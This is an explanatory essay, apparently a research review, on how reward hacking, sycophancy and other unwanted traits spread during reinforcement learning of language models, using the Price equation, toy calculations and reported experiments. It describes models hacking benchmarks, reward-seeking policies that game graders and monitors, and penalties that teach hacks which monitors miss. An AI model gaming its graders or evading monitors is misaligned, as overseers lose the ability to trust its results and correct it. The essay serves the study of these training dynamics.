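### Habits, goals and graders

Another explanation is that different kinds of misbehaviour spread differently. Astral Codex Ten summarises an essay by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, *Models May Behave Differently In Graded Episodes*, which separates reflexes from goal-seeking. A reflex, such as writing in a clickbait style even after the user has repeatedly objected, requires no reasoning. Goal-seeking requires a plan with many steps. Nostalgebraist suspects that reflexes spread from graded tasks to ordinary use, while goal-seeking appears only where the plan would achieve its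 goal.

His evidence is his daily work with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable. Both have a record of hacking benchmarks, but neither has made any elaborate attempt to deceive him. One person's experience can't rule out rare misconduct, but the idea can be tested. If it is right, the counselling policy that learned to open its replies with "Okay" should carry that habit into other tasks more readily than a coding policy carries over a planned exploit of its tests.

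John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes between two types of grader, according to Astral Codex Ten's reading of his comment on the essay. A model can hack an automatic grader outright, but it can only flatter or game one that applies a looser rubric. Models treat people like the second type, so their misconduct in conversation is subtler. On this view, the problem also occurs in conversation, but a test that looks for sabotage or theft would miss it.

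Good conduct in conversation and cheating on code could come from the same strategy. OpenAI defines *reward-seeking* as forming beliefs about the grader and acting on what the model believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor during use. A reward-seeking policy would be polite where a preference model rewards politeness and would cheat where a faulty test rewards cheating, so its politeness would not be evidence that preference training had corrected the cheating. Qi and colleagues say it is very hard to tell from normal alignment evaluations that Hacker-Opus is misaligned.

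A mixture of rewards may itself favour reward-seeking. In Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, a pattern of reasoning becomes more common to the extent that it produces behaviour that training reinforces, and its final share also depends on how likely it was at the start. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that earn reward without it. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win, even when it starts out very rare.

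For example, suppose each useful update multiplies the odds of a pattern by 1.1, and 100 updates are divided equally among five kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 20 useful updates, which multiply its odds by about 6.7. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, helps on all five kinds, so it gets all 100 updates and its odds are multiplied by about 13,800. Even if it started 1,000 times rarer than the trick, it would end up about twice as common. With only one kind of task, both would get all 100 updates, and reward-seeking would remain 1,000 times rarer.

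This calculation assumes that reasoning about the grader helps equally on every task and that the policy sometimes does it. In a joint study with OpenAI, the safety organisation Apollo Research found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking in real models over the course of training. If the variety of rewards contributes to this increase, adding more types could remove individual exploits while making the model more likely to look for others.

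### Good conduct learned in conversation

OpenAI has tested whether behaviour spreads in the opposite direction, from conversations to other tasks. It built realistic conversations in health, education, law and other fields, each designed to test a trait such as honesty or openness to correction when the model is under pressure. It then added a small amount of this material to an ordinary reinforcement learning run.

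The resulting model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The benchmarks covered honesty, flattery, deception and reward hacking, among other things. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking and deception. Prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour had much less effect than on the baseline model, and later training on harmful material eroded the new traits less.

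Good behaviour learned in conversations can therefore carry over to tests of cheating. But this training rewarded the desired traits directly, while an ordinary preference score rewards whatever judges prefer, so the result doesn't show that adding ordinary preference training to a coding run would reduce cheating. A model that resists harmful fine-tuning may still learn to cheat during a long run on tests that keep rewarding exploits.

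Learned behaviour spread broadly in this study but narrowly in Hacker-Opus. The OpenAI researchers conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens basic patterns of behaviour that work across domains. Their training rewarded the same traits in many settings, whereas the 80 flawed environments rewarded cheating only in graded tasks. A policy may therefore learn both general honesty and an exception for graded tasks, depending on which settings the rewards cover.

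### The Price equation

Comparing a model before and after training shows whether a behaviour became more common, but not how the updates changed it. Soubki and colleagues analyse the change with an equation that George Price introduced in evolutionary biology in 1970. They use the term *trait hitchhiking* for cases where a trait that the reward does not target becomes more or less common because responses with that trait gain or lose probability. Selective breeding can have a similar effect. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, their descendants also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

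Let $s_t(x,a)$ be the amount of a trait in response $a$ to prompt $x$ at step $t$, and $T_t$ its average over all responses the policy might give. An update multiplies the probability of each response by

$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(a \mid x)}{\pi_t(a \mid x)}$$

The average trait then changes by

$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

The first term, selection, is positive if responses with more of the trait become more likely. The second, transmission, measures changes in the trait score of a fixed response. It is zero for any trait a judge can read in the text, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for a trait measured inside the network, because training can change how the network represents the same text.

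Suppose the trait is an overconfident summary at the end of a programming answer, and the reward is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. An update makes every passing response 20% more likely and every failing one 20% less likely.

| Response | Share before | $\omega$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, overconfident | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Passes, not overconfident | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
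| Fails, overconfident | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Fails, not overconfident | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

The share of overconfident responses rises from 40% to 44%, even though the reward never measured confidence. The equation gives the same increase. The average of $\omega s$ is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the average of $\omega$ is 1, so the covariance is 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04. If overconfident summaries had been equally common among passing and failing responses, the covariance would have been zero and their share would have stayed at 40%.

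The covariance in the equation is with the change in probability, not with the reward. Reward and change in probability are closely related only if each response is reinforced independently of the others. In an idealised update of this kind, $\omega = 1 + \eta A$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ a small step size, and the trait changes by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, s)$. In a real network, an update on one response also changes the probability of others, so a behaviour can spread to prompts that the reward never scored.

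The equation can measure this spread because the prompts used for measurement need not be the ones used for training. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so the average of $\omega$ is 1 for every prompt. For a trait visible in the text, the total change is therefore a weighted average of the changes on each kind of task $d$:

$$\Delta T_t = \sum_d q_d\,\mathrm{Cov}_d(\omega_t, s)$$

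where $q_d$ is that task's share of the test prompts. This follows from the Price equation and the fixed mix of test prompts. A hypothetical example shows why the separate terms matter more than the total:

| Test prompts | Misconduct at the start | After an update on code | After an update on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded coding tasks | 20% | 24.0% | 23.8% |
| Conversations | 2% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

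Here the coding update multiplies the rate of misconduct by 1.2 on code and 1.05 in conversation. The conversation update multiplies it by 0.99 on code and 0.8 in conversation. After both updates, misconduct is less common than at the start in conversation but more common on code. A developer who measured only conversations would conclude that the preference reward had more than offset the increase caused by the coding update.

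### How well the equation tracks real training

Soubki and colleagues first trained an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality, but a separate trait was correlated with that quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not produce a trait that none of the answers had.

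They then trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. The researchers measured sycophancy on 512 questions with wrong suggestions by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt suggested it with how often it chose that option when the prompt suggested a different wrong one.

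When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the suggestion had almost no effect by the end. This fits the incentives, because guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. A policy that can't do the arithmetic gains nothing by following suggestions that are right at that rate, but doubles its score by following suggestions that are right half the time.

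The answer key was correct throughout, so repairing the reward would not have helped. The model had learned from the prompts to rely on a clue that later became misleading. After 100 updates, the equation's estimate of the change in sycophancy was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means following every suggestion.

A third experiment tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter Qwen model while it trained on GSM8K. The researchers identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into thousands of features. Features that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those more active in wrong answers generally became less so. Most of this change happened in the first three to five steps, although accuracy kept improving. The estimated and measured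 changes had a correlation of 0.98. To keep the transmission term at zero, the researchers trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which would often be impractical in a full training run.

The close agreement is partly expected, because the Price equation follows from the definition of an average. The experiments show that a sample of responses is enough to estimate its terms. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting that cannot forecast later steps. They tested each trait only on the kind of task used in training, so they did not measure whether traits spread from code to conversation.

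Long responses would make the estimates harder. A response's factor $\omega$ is the product of the factors for its tokens. If every token in a response of 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the whole response would become about 21,000 times more likely, and a few such responses could dominate the sample. Very rare misconduct would usually be missing from the sample.

### Penalising a trait

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the task reward, but they did not test it:

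$$r_{\text{aug}}(x,a) = r_{\text{task}}(x,a) - \lambda\,s(x,a)$$

In the idealised update, the trait stops growing on a prompt once

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_{\text{task}}, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

In the programming example, the covariance is 0.10 and the variance is 0.24, so the penalty must be at least 0.42. This equals the difference in pass rates between overconfident responses (75%) and the others (33%). A smaller penalty slows the growth of overconfidence but doesn't stop it. The required penalty also changes during training as the link between the trait and success becomes stronger or weaker.

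A penalty for reward hacking depends on a monitor that can detect it. Hu, Ward and colleagues warn that penalising detected hacks can teach the policy to hack in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that is useful early in training may fail to detect hacks later. Suppose 20% of responses solve the task honestly, 20% are hacks that the monitor catches, 10% are hacks that it misses, and the rest fail. Without a penalty, the first three groups all receive a reward of 1. If the penalty cancels the reward for caught hacks, GRPO's advantage for missed hacks rises from 1.00 to 1.53, because fewer responses are rewarded. Honest solutions get the same increase, but missed hacks now make up a third of the rewarded responses instead of a fifth.

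Their alternative, GRAFT, lets the policy learn from detected hacks instead of penalising them, but confines that learning to a designated set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, removing these parameters could prevent even hacks that the monitors had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. This may be because detected and undetected hacks rely on a common tendency that training stores in the removable parameters. Training a separate specialist for each reward also separates updates, but by task, so a coding specialist would still learn to hack its own tests.

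### Tracing a trait to a training pressure

The Price equation gives the size of a change but doesn't identify which part of training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) addresses this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, who include co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that they verified the framework across reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They aim to identify which pressures increase misaligned traits, so that developers can intervene at the cause.

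For a summed reward, the idealised update already allows a simple division of this kind:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1 + w\,r_2,\ s) = \mathrm{Cov}(r_1, s) + w\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_2, s)$$

Suppose overconfidence has a covariance of 0.10 with passing the tests and −0.04 with a preference score. With equal weights the sum is 0.06, so overconfidence grows even though training on the preference score alone would reduce it. The preference score would need 2.5 times the weight of the tests to keep overconfidence constant.

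This division isn't possible when no response receives both rewards, but a developer could save the policy before and after an update on each kind of prompt and measure the trait on both kinds. The result may depend on what the policy learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They write that researchers still lack a principled way to predict from an agent's training history how it will behave in a new setting.
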